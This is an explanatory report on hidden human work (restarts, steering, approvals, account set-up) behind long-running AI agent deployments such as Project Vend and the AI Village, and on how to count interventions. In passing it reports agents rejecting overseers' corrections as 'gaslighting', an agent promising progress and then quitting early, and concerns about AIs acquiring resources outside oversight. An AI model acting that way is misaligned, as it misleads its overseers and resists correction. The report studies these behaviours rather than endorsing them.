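# Hidden human upkeep in long-running AI agent deployments

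## Long-running AI agents and the people who keep them running

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and acts again. Most agents run for minutes or hours on a task that someone has just given them. Since 2024, a few people and organisations have left agents running in public for weeks or months to manage a shop, raise money for charity or entertain an audience. They or their followers have often called these agents autonomous, but people opened the agents' accounts, paid for their computing, restarted them after crashes, corrected them when they got confused and did physical tasks for them. In this report, upkeep means human work that keeps a deployed agent running or on course, whether or not the agent asked for it. Upkeep is hidden if someone reading the deployment's public description would not learn of it.

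Only a few cases are well known. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company, working with the evaluation firm Andon Labs, had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Since April 2025, the charity AI Digest has run the AI Village, also called the Agent Village, where it gives a growing group of agents a computer each, a shared chat and a goal to pursue. Truth Terminal is an X account, started by Andy Ayrey in 2024, where a language model posts. It became famous for promoting a cryptocurrency. Moltbook is a discussion site, opened in January 2026, where AI agents are supposed to post while humans watch.

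### The loop, the scaffold and the notes

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the steps in advance and the code calls the model at fixed points. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses its tools as it goes.

The model in an AI agent takes in text and sometimes images, and puts out text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, does everything else, including supplying the model's prompts, tools and memory and restarting it. Binksmith describes how this works in the AI Village in *How the AI Village works*. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that describes its situation and lists the available tools. The model replies in a set format with one action, such as typing some text, clicking at certain coordinates or sending a chat message. The Village's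 server carries out the action, takes a screenshot, adds it to a new prompt and calls the model again. If the server stops, the agent also stops until a person or another program restarts the loop.

The work of restarting an agent can shift from people to the scaffold over time. When Anthropic's engineers first built a hosted service for long-running agents, they put all of an agent's parts into one container, an isolated computing environment, and had to recover it by hand when it hung. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how they later separated the parts so that the software could detect a failed container and start a new one. Restarts were still needed, but the engineers had written them into the scaffold.

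Memory also limits long runs. A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Everything the model is to take into account has to fit in that window, from the standing instructions to the latest screenshot, and an agent in a loop adds more with every action. Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that no window now in prospect would hold a full 24-hour run.

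A model's performance slips well before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term "context rot" for the way a model recalls information in its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Part of the cause is the model's architecture, which relates every token to every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. Training data also contains fewer long sequences than short ones.

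An agent that runs for weeks has to work from notes. In Project Vend, the shopkeeping agent had tools for recording information such as its balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window. In the Village, the scaffold prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down whatever it wants to keep. The agent then starts a new session with little besides its notes. When the notes grow too long, the scaffold prompts the agent to condense them.

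This works, but it loses information, because whoever or whatever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later and sometimes guesses wrong. Binksmith mentions that a Village agent will sometimes leave its Twitter account out of its notes and never tweet again. Agents there can search a log of the Village's past, but they do so only if something prompts them. A lost password, or a false belief carried from one set of notes to the next, is the sort of fault that a person ends up fixing.

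### Why a deployment is not a long benchmark

Most published measurements of agents come from benchmarks, which leave little room for human upkeep. A typical benchmark task starts from a clean, prepared state and ends with an automatic grade. If the agent gets stuck halfway, it fails the task, and the next attempt starts from a clean state.

Nothing resets in an open-ended deployment. Last week's bad purchase is still on the shelf, and a suspended account stays suspended. Often the deployment has no set end. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the deployment and can change or stop it, usually wants to see what happens next, and so is strongly tempted to help when the agent gets stuck.

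Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, defend this practice. They want to know the most that agents can do on messy real tasks, and if an agent halts at a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), evaluators learn very little about whether it can build software. They also acknowledge that without careful records of who stepped in, headline results can overstate how autonomous the agent was. In their survey of the field, nearly every published evaluation of this type lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability.

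Kapoor and colleagues' own trial is much better documented than most. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. People spent about eight hours setting up the machine, the logging and the accounts. The agent then took roughly 45 minutes to write and submit a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to approval and security requirements or to a scaffold crash that required a manual restart. The fifth was needed because the agent could not find credentials the team had already given it, a memory failure of the sort described above. Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth against the agent, and acknowledge that treating the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call.

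It seems a fair call for their purpose. Whether it is fair in general depends on what one takes "autonomous" to mean.

### Three claims inside the word "autonomous"

People who call an agent autonomous may mean that no human chose its individual actions, that it needed no human help to finish its work, or that it needed no human to keep its server running, its bills paid and its accounts open. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

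Suppose Marta sets up an agent to write and sell a weekly newsletter about birds in her county. The agent picks the topics, writes the issues, sets the price and answers subscribers, and Marta doesn't read anything before it goes out. In the sixth week her bank card expires and the hosting company sends her a warning, so she enters the new card number. In the ninth week a software update makes the program hang, and she restarts it. Marta can truthfully say that no human chose anything the agent did, and she can probably say that it wrote and sold every issue without help, but the agent would have been gone by the seventh week if she hadn't updated her card.

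The crash in the App Store trial matters little for judging whether an agent can publish an app, but it may be the most informative of the five interventions for judging whether the agent could have carried on with nobody there. According to the published account, a person had to get the scaffold running again.

Engineers drew a similar distinction well before language-model agents existed. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, which is an entity's ability to take care of itself. Neither implies the other. They also object to ranking machines on a single scale of autonomy, partly because a machine can be high in self-directedness and low in self-sufficiency in the same situation, as Marta's agent is. For a long-running agent, self-sufficiency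 still covers two things worth separating: getting the work done and staying in operation.

Recent frameworks for AI agents mostly return to ranking autonomy in levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels range from a user who directs everything to a user who only observes. The paper treats the level as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must ask before each step has low autonomy, while a weak agent that does simple arithmetic unattended has high autonomy. This distinction is useful for designing oversight, but the "user" is whoever makes the initial request. An engineer who restarts the server at night need not count as a user, so an agent could be placed at the top level even if someone works full time to keep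 it running.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that nearly every definition of an agent mentions autonomy, but the field has no standard way to classify or measure it. Two apparently contradictory statements can therefore both be reasonable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Binksmith writes of observing the "fully autonomous efforts" of the Village's agents, meaning that AI Digest had closed the chat to outsiders and could be confident that the agents' strategies were their own. Binksmith's claim is about who chose the actions, so it is compatible with AI Digest providing the accounts, making repairs and paying about $10,000 a month in running costs.

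### Why the people drop out of the story

Automation has long involved concealed human work. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Viennese court a chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, which later beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. A chess master sat inside the cabinet and moved the pieces with levers and magnets. Owners exhibited the machine for more than eighty years, and a full explanation appeared in print only after a fire destroyed it.

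The Turk was a deception in which a hidden human made every move. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes a more ordinary arrangement, in which workers step in when software cannot finish a job that customers think is automatic. For example, if an Uber driver had shaved off his beard and his morning selfie no longer matched the photo on file, the software would flag the account, and a worker, perhaps in Hyderabad, would compare the two pictures under a time limit. By Gray and Suri's figures, about one in a hundred Uber pickups in the United States, some 13,000 a day, involved such a check, and neither driver nor passenger knew. The book also describes people whose job is to tend automated processes when the machines get stuck or break down, which is much closer to the work of keeping an AI agent running.

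Money partly explains why this upkeep goes unreported, since a company that sells automation looks better when fewer people seem to be involved. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of research on work and computing, argues that profit drives firms to make such labour invisible. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which looks at delivery robots, calls the result "fauxtomation", a word it borrows from the critic Astra Taylor. The review also notes a less sinister reason: people who serve as infrastructure become visible only when something breaks down. After a successful restart there is no breakdown to notice, and the person who did it may think of it as housekeeping, outside the experiment, and so omit it from the write-up without meaning to mislead anyone.

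Something similar seems to have happened even to Kapoor and colleagues. Their table of earlier evaluations lists the human role in the AI Village as "Setup-only", although Binksmith describes steering messages in a typical week, pauses for repairs and a rule that humans approve contact with strangers. One of the paper's authors works at AI Digest, so the team is unlikely to have been unaware of this work. They probably left it out because small, routine tasks are hard to fit into one cell of a table.

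### What hangs on it

Human upkeep matters partly because forecasts that AI will take over whole jobs, rather than tasks within them, assume agents can be left alone. In explaining why it ran Project Vend, Anthropic says that models' economic usefulness is limited by how long they can work, over days or weeks, without human intervention. The project's shop lost money, and Anthropic still concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because better tools and models could fix many of the failures. That may be right, but an agent that does a clerk's job and takes up an hour of an engineer's day costs more than one that does the job alone, and a forecaster who doesn't know about the engineer's time will underestimate the cost.

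The other reason is safety. Some researchers fear AI systems that keep themselves running outside anyone's control, and Anthropic raises the possibility that more capable AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. The relevant claim here is that an agent can keep itself running. Months of unsupervised posting or trading are little evidence of that if somebody was renewing the server the whole time.

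Hidden upkeep makes agents look more independent than they are, but not every human act is proof that the agent needed it. Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. Because a failure would have cost so much, NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage the rovers, and some of the rovers' capabilities for acting alone went unused. Similarly, an operator who insists on approving an agent's emails may be holding back an agent that would have kept running without approval, whether well or badly.

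## Deciding which human work counts as upkeep

To judge a deployment, a reader therefore has to sort the human work by what it did for the agent, then decide whether the agent needed each item.

### Seven kinds of upkeep

The table sorts upkeep by what an agent would have to do for itself if nobody tended it. The AI Village examples come from Binksmith.

| Kind of upkeep | What the agent would have to do alone | Example |
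|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Open its own accounts and earn the money for its computing | AI Digest gives each new Village agent a computer, a Google account and a GitHub account |
| Technical repair | Detect and fix faults in its own scaffold, even after the loop has stopped | AI Digest pauses the Village to fix the scaffold |
| Steering | Choose its goals and catch its own mistakes and false beliefs | A staff member told the agents in Anthropic's shop that a contract to buy onions would break US law |
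| Approval gates | Judge which of its actions would be harmful or unwelcome | Village agents must ask before they contact strangers |
| Physical and legal work | Hire people or run machines, and find someone who can sign for it | Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge in Anthropic's shop |
| Replacing the model or retiring the agent | Move to another model when the provider withdraws the old one | AI Digest retired a few agents that struggled with the scaffold or kept disrupting the others |
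| Help from customers, viewers and donors | Get unstuck, find ideas and pay its way without favours | In 2025, viewers in the Village's chat helped agents that had got stuck |

Some acts belong in two categories. If AI Digest pauses the Village to fix a tool and then explains the new version to the agents, the fix counts as repair and the explanation as steering, and a careful log would include both.

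The list also needs a limit, since every business depends on power stations and the staff of cloud companies. A workable one is to count work that people did specifically for this deployment and leave out services that anyone can buy on the same terms. Marta's new card number counts, but the hosting company's night shift and restarts that the scaffold performs on its own don't. Opening accounts before launch counts as provisioning, which is best kept separate from interventions during the run, as Kapoor and colleagues did with their eight hours of set-up.

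Outsiders' actions are hard to log as upkeep because they can hinder the agent as well as help it. One employee suggested that Anthropic's shop take pre-orders, and the agent turned the idea into a "Custom Concierge" service. Anthropic reports that others talked the agent into giving discounts and free items. Telling the agent how to run the shop is closer to unpaid steering than to ordinary trade, such as buying a drink.

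### Four questions to ask of each item

Knowing the kind of work doesn't settle how much it says about the agent. For that, a reader can ask:

1. Would the run have stopped or failed without it?
2. Did the agent notice the need and ask?
3. Did the operator impose it, for safety or convenience, although the agent could have done without it?
4. Did the operator disclose it to the public, and to the agent?

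Most deployments happen only once, so nobody can be sure what would have happened without a particular human act, but some records allow more than a guess. According to Binksmith, AI Digest sometimes messages the Village's agents when they drift far from their goal, but often leaves them alone to see where they end up. Comparing the two kinds of cases would give some idea of how much the messages matter. It also helps to be specific about what would have failed, because a hung agent does nothing until someone restarts it, while one with a false belief may keep working badly for weeks.

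Whether the agent asked for help matters because asking is part of maintenance. An agent that requests a missing password has found the fault and somebody who can fix it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. When people interrupted it, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude classified the reasons, and these were coding sessions with a user close by, so the proportions may be quite different in a shop that runs for weeks. The split still makes sense, because an agent can notice missing access more easily than its own mistake, and it can't ask for anything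 once its loop has stopped. We therefore can't assess an agent's judgement from an unrequested restart, but we can learn a lot about whether it could have stayed in operation.

The question about imposed work needs the most care. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how the oil company ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do separately from what it allows the agent to do. One of its agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The company judges the agent capable of planning and completing the whole job once given a goal, but has a person approve consequential actions because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data downstream. Zheng and colleagues call this gap between capability and permission "not a deficiency" but "a deliberate governance choice".

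That is a fair description if the capability rating is right. The company based the rating on how the agent plans and uses its tools, and chose not to let it work unsupervised, so the evidence that it could manage alone is indirect. An operator can always say that its staff were only being careful. That claim is stronger where people have loosened the rules and watched what happened. At Anthropic, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues, partly from this data, that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

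Work can also be both needed and imposed. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that the shopkeeping agent would always check with a human before buying anything. If the humans had walked away, the shop would have run out of stock because of Anthropic's rule, and the failure would be little evidence of whether the agent could pay a supplier. The test is whether the agent would have carried on if the rule had been removed along with the person. If so, the operator imposed the work; otherwise, the agent needed it.

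Disclosure comes in degrees. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) says the vending machine's premise was that an agent would run a business "with no human input". Lichtenberg also reports that Andon Labs' later shop employs people, and that the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson claims only that there are no human "decision-makers". The shop workers' labor isn't hidden, because the article mentions it, but a reader who remembers only the opening would underestimate the human involvement.

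It is easy to overlook whether the agent has been told about the human help. In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs played the part of the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive". An agent can't plan for the loss of help that it doesn't know it is getting. Its dealings with a supplier are also weaker evidence about real trade if the supplier is a member of the project. Sometimes people leave agents uninformed by accident. AI Digest occasionally has to message the Village's agents because it forgot to tell them how something works, and it would be harsh to count that message against the agents.

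### Cases that could go either way

It seems unfair to count a paid restocker against an agent, since a human shop owner would also pay someone to fill the shelves. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, the agent, Luna, posted job listings and held phone interviews because it needed staff, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. If the shop's takings covered the wages and Luna could replace anyone who left, shelf-stacking would be a business cost like electricity. But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, and Lichtenberg reports that it formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. Presumably it would owe them wages even if the shop sold nothing. It therefore makes sense to treat the shelf-stacking as a business cost, and the lease, employment contracts and wage guarantee as upkeep.

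Paid workers may also do some steering. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on a café where the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. The agent then suggested using a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Staff correct human managers too, but few managers would need that correction. Corrections of this sort belong in the log even when they come from paid staff.

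The weekly goal in the AI Village is harder to classify. It could be seen as an ordinary work assignment, which AI Digest sets because it wants to study something new. The agents don't seem to need it to keep going, since AI Digest regularly lets them choose their own goals for a week. But an agent with no keeper would have to find its own purpose month after month, and a new goal every Monday may also rescue agents from stalled projects. Such a rescue would be upkeep, whatever AI Digest intended. A new goal is best logged as steering, but separately from corrections. It weakens a claim that the agents chose what to do, but has little bearing on whether they could have stayed in operation.

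An approval gate usually reflects the operator's caution, as at ExxonMobil. The Village's gate on contacting strangers is less clear. AI Digest introduced it after seeing agents overestimate, or fail to consider, how much their messages would benefit the recipients, so people were supplying judgement that the agents had lacked. Yet without the gate the agents could have gone on sending emails, at least until a provider suspended their accounts. The gate is therefore evidence that the agents had poor judgement about outreach, but hardly any evidence that they would have stopped without it. Knowing the share of requests that the reviewers refused would help establish how much they contributed. Approving nearly every request would have changed little, but if they refused half, they were partly responsible for the agents' good behaviour towards strangers.

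Requiring a user's approval may matter less than it seems to when judging how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to earn money carries much the same risk as one that earns money without asking.

When an operator upgrades the model in the middle of a run, it is unclear whether the agent is still the same one. During Project Vend, Anthropic moved the shopkeeper from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and also gave it new tools and instructions. The shop did much better afterwards. The upgrade could be seen as replacing a struggling manager, which is one of the largest interventions an operator can make. But it could also be seen as optional, since the shop was still open despite losing money and Anthropic wanted to see what newer models could do.

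For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use or in pilots. They found that upgrading to a newer model can break an agent's workflow, because the prompts and scaffold fit the old model's behaviour. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones. But an operator can't put off replacement forever, since agents have left the Village when companies shut down their models.

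The safest course is to count a model swap as an intervention and treat the time before and after it as separate runs. Feng and colleagues take a similar position. They propose certificates that would cap the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate and would lapse if the agent's model, tools or environment changed. An eight-month run with three models may be good evidence that the scaffold and the people maintaining it lasted eight months, but no single model ran for that long.

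### What published autonomy scales leave out

Researchers have ranked levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines to the car industry's levels of driving automation and recent scales for AI. *Defining AI Agents* groups the recent AI scales by what they rank: the tasks the agent performs without supervision, the agent's role, or the user's role.

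Feng and colleagues rank the user's role in five levels. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for support. ("Operator" here doesn't mean the person or organisation running a deployment.) At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who supplies preferences and direction while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent meets a blocker, such as a missing password, a failure it can't get past or an action that needs a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency but can't otherwise affect what it does.

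This scale includes some upkeep, such as supplying a password, which is an approver's job. But it describes interactions between an agent and its user, and much maintenance happens elsewhere. The AI Village would be hard to place on it. Its gate on outreach suggests level 4, its occasional unrequested steering messages suggest a lower level, and the people who repair its scaffold and pay its bills don't affect the level.

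Set-up work can be overlooked in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 30 commercial products. It rated HubSpot's Breeze agents at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing them, and at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers. Both ratings are reasonable, but a company that quotes only the second hides the customer's work.

Scales that rank something other than the user's role don't fill the gap. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats autonomy as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help, which doesn't cover what happens between tasks. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the code that runs an agent for its impact and oversight. A reader of that code may find an approval gate but can't tell who restarted the server at night. Zheng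 and colleagues come closer, because their highest capability level requires enough monitoring and adaptation to run independently for long periods. They rated the drilling-data agent below that level partly because it didn't continuously monitor itself. However, they don't say how to measure this.

Counting interventions seems more promising than ranking roles, but the published counts mostly cover approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than a set number of human interventions. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the number of mandatory human gates in a workflow by the number of consequential decisions, so 3 gates among 60 decisions give a rate of 0.05. It suggests reporting this rate beside the autonomy level, since systems at the same level can differ greatly in how much they depend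 on people. This is an improvement, but gates are the kind of help that operators are most likely to have imposed, and the rate omits other kinds, such as a nightly restart. An agent that needed that restart but had no gates would score zero.

Feng and colleagues' proposed "assisted evaluation" measures more directly how much help an agent needs. The evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent falls short of a chosen pass rate, the evaluator repeats the test with increasing user involvement until it passes. The result is the least help the agent needed, which can be much less than it would get in ordinary use. The method suits short tasks that can be restarted, but it would be slow and costly for a shop that has to run for months.

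The most useful model comes from chemistry. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) rate the autonomy of laboratories where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The rating depends on how far people have to take part in the cycle of experiments. Separately, they ask researchers to report how long the lab has run with and without assistance. In one of their own studies, the lab could run for up to a month without stopping or needing cleaning, but one chemical spoiled within two days and someone had to keep replacing it. The lab's unassisted lifetime was therefore two days, and its assisted lifetime was up to a month.

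An AI agent's unassisted lifetime is harder to measure, because people often step in before they have to, so the longest stretch without help may be much shorter than the agent could have managed. Even so, a reader would learn more from the two figures than from a level from 1 to 5. Marta's newsletter had an assisted lifetime of at least nine weeks and would have lasted about six without her.

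## Finding and counting human interventions

An operator could work out both lifetimes from a log of every human act during the run. Few operators publish one, so a reader usually has to reconstruct the log from partial records.

### Where upkeep leaves a trace

| Where to look | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's report | What staff remember doing, and why | Routine work that nobody thought worth mentioning |
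| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Goals, rules and reminders that people wrote in | When each line went in, and what had gone wrong beforehand |
| Public chat log | The wording and time of messages to the agents | Repairs, payments and approvals that happened elsewhere |
| Released transcripts | What an agent saw and did before and after an intervention | Work outside the agent's view, and how long it took |
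| Code history | Dated changes to the scaffold | Restarts, and repairs that needed no new code |
| Leaked or exposed database | Who owned an account, and sometimes its settings or private messages | Whether the owner wrote or approved a particular post |
| Posting times | Gaps, and rhythms that suggest a timer or a human | The cause of any particular gap |

A line in a system prompt is easy to overlook, but it may replace many corrections. Binksmith mentions that the Gemini agents in the AI Village get extra reminders in their prompt because they kept making the same mistakes. One reminder is to look up an element's pixel coordinates before clicking on it. If a staff member typed that into the chat every weekday morning, it would add five interventions to the weekly count, but putting it in the prompt adds none, even though the agents get the same help.

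Agents' notes are a poor record of human help. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a game in which the agents voted out one agent after it had a technical failure. The next day a Village administrator explained that the fault had been real, but another agent still wrote in its memory that the agent they voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Another time, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. Anyone who searched the agents' memories for repairs and corrections would misread both episodes.

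Summaries written by a model also need checking. AI Digest warns that the Claude-written summaries in its timeline of the Village may contain inaccuracies. According to one summary, the agents emailed more than 50 NGOs during a campaign against poverty and got no responses. Kozobarich reports that Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably automatic, which the agents then cited as a sign of their tool's usefulness. AI Digest has released more than a year of full transcripts to researchers, and these should settle such questions.

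Even the company that supplies the model can miss a lot of human intervention. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's agent belong to the same session. It also notes that an agent may look autonomous in the company's data when a human reviews the work later.

A missing record suggests that an intervention didn't happen only if the intervention would have been recorded. AI Digest's messages to the agents appear in the Village's chat, so a day without any is good evidence that nobody steered the agents by message, but it is no evidence about whether anyone fixed a computer.

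### Turning the record into a rate

The simplest summary of such a record is the intervention rate, the number of interventions divided by the time the agent ran. Its inverse, the average running time per intervention, is easier to picture.

According to Binksmith's June 2026 account on the AI Village blog, the project's agents ran for 20 hours a week. Staff typically sent one message to start the week's goal and "maybe 1-4 steering messages" after that, or 2 to 5 interventions a week.

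- **Per run-hour:** 20 ÷ 5 = 4 and 20 ÷ 2 = 10, so people intervened once per 4 to 10 hours of the Village's running time.
- **Per agent-hour:** 15 agents running for 20 hours make 300 agent-hours. 300 ÷ 5 = 60 and 300 ÷ 2 = 150, so people intervened once per 60 to 150 agent-hours.

Counting only steering messages, humans intervened once every 5 to 20 run-hours, or once every 75 to 300 agent-hours if the Village had 15 agents. It had slightly more than 15, so the true intervals in agent-hours were a little longer.

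All these figures describe the same week, and an operator trying to impress people would quote the 300. Agent-hours suit help that goes to one agent, such as resetting its computer. But AI Digest posts its steering messages in a group chat, where many agents read them at once, so the typical gap between staff messages for an agent in the Village was much closer to 4 to 10 hours than to 60 to 150.

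Adding agents also improves the figure per agent-hour without making any agent more independent. By the time Kozobarich wrote about the Village, it had 27 agents running eight hours a day, or 1,080 agent-hours over five days. The same 2 to 5 messages would then come to one per 216 to 540 agent-hours. This assumes the number of messages stays the same, but staff may well send more to a bigger Village.

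The label on a published figure can mislead. AI Digest's timeline lists 15 "agent hours" for a five-day goal in October 2025, when several agents were running for three hours a day. The figure seems to be run-hours, the running time of the whole Village (five days times three hours). Reading it as the agents' combined hours would understate their total by a factor equal to the number of agents.

How long the agents are switched off also matters. On the mid-2026 schedule, the Village was idle for 148 of the 168 hours in a week, which gave staff plenty of time to fix things without interrupting the agents. Staff who maintain a server that runs all night don't have that time. A rate of interventions per run-hour should therefore come with the number of calendar days and the daily schedule.

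The count seems to be an estimate for an ordinary week, since it is qualified with "typically" and "maybe." It could be quite different in a week when something broke badly. Because the transcripts are available, a researcher could replace the estimate with an exact count for each week, at least for messages.

### Why the rate needs human hours and severity beside it

The message count leaves out the staff's decisions on whether the Village's agents may contact strangers, the repairs themselves, and the accounts that AI Digest sets up for each new agent. Binksmith doesn't give numbers for these. Suppose that in one week staff ruled on ten requests and made two repairs, as well as sending their 2 to 5 messages. The total would be 14 to 17 interventions, or one every 1.2 to 1.4 run-hours. The agents could therefore seem to need people every ten run-hours or about every run-hour, depending entirely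 on what the operator decided to count.

Account set-up is better reported in hours than counted in the rate. It takes more work for some of the Village's new agents than for others. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so AI Digest set up a script that lets it use Gmail through text commands.

Automating upkeep can also remove it from the count of human interventions. Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, during a run of short, technically broken sessions, kept promising to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually needed an automatic nudge for idle agents. If a person had sent those nudges, the intervention rate would have been higher, but the agent would have depended on them just as much.

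A count alone also gives a one-line hint the same weight as a weekend of rebuilding. Reporting human hours helps, provided they include time spent watching, such as all 20 hours when someone watches an agent for that long and steps in only twice.

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users appear to supervise the agent less if you count approvals but more if you count interruptions. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems right, but they may still spend just as much time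 on supervision.

The severity of interventions matters at least as much as the number of hours between them. Marta intervened twice in nine weeks, or once per 756 hours, which is a far lower rate than the Village's. But the new card number and the restart were each necessary to keep her newsletter running. The Village's agents would probably have carried on without most of their steering messages, though perhaps towards the wrong goal.

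A rough grading would capture this. For each intervention, the operator could record whether, without it, the run would have stopped, the agent would have failed at its goal, the agent would have done somewhat worse, or little would have changed. Marta's entry might then read, "Two interventions in 1,512 run-hours, ten minutes of work, both needed to keep the newsletter going." Operators will sometimes guess wrong about what would have happened, but recording their guesses lets readers dispute them.

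### What other agents' figures measure

Hardly anyone publishes interventions per hour. The closest figures count by the session, the step, the day or the task.

At Anthropic, human interventions per Claude Code session fell 39% in four months, from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post what counted as one intervention, or whether sessions became longer or shorter. If the average session had also shrunk by 39%, the number of interventions per hour would have stayed the same. Claude judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded, and by its judgments the success rate on hard tasks doubled. That doubling makes it more likely that the agent needed less help, though staff may also have become better at writing instructions.

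Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it stopped, across all users' interactive sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users joined.

Anthropic uses these measurements to argue that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its best evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly and didn't jump when a new model came out. Part of the rise must therefore come from something other than the model, such as growing trust or more ambitious tasks. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that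 would take a person nearly five hours. But as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure measures task difficulty. An agent might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, so short turns don't necessarily mean that people are limiting its autonomy.

The claim is plausible for coding, where running the program exposes many mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about agents that run for weeks, because even after a 45-minute turn, a user is there to start the next one.

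Most agents in business use have had far less autonomy than that. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened. The researchers received 306 responses between July and October 2025, mostly through events, an online course and professional networks, and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved considerably since then.

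The ten-step figure also partly reflects how far organisations let agents run on their own. Pan and colleagues found that organisations deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, which would mean they chose to require much of the human work. But practitioners named reliability as their biggest problem, so they had some reason to think the agents wouldn't manage alone.

*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an agent running machine-learning experiments operated continuously for more than 30 days on four projects, with a human directive about once every three to five days. Most directives were major changes of direction, such as switching to another family of models, and the agent chose the day-to-day settings itself. With one directive every 72 to 120 hours, this agent looks far more independent than the Village, which had one message every 4 to 10 hours.

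Much of the difference comes from how the running time is spent. Training a neural network takes up at least 90% of it, and during training a simple program checks every 15 minutes that the process is still running, without calling the language model. In Zhang's breakdown of a day with eight hours of training, the agent spends only 20 to 40 minutes planning, writing code and reviewing results. At that rate, the agent does between 1 hour and 3 hours 20 minutes of work per project in three to five days. Zhang doesn't specify whether the directives were for one project or all four. If they covered all four, the range is roughly 4 to 13 hours, which is close to the Village's.

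Zhang also counted only directives, leaving out repairs, the setup of four servers and the project briefs that a human wrote and the agent couldn't change. The software lets people edit the agent's memory directly, and it isn't clear whether such edits counted as directives. Zhang was both the developer and the only author, so no outsider checked what went into the count.

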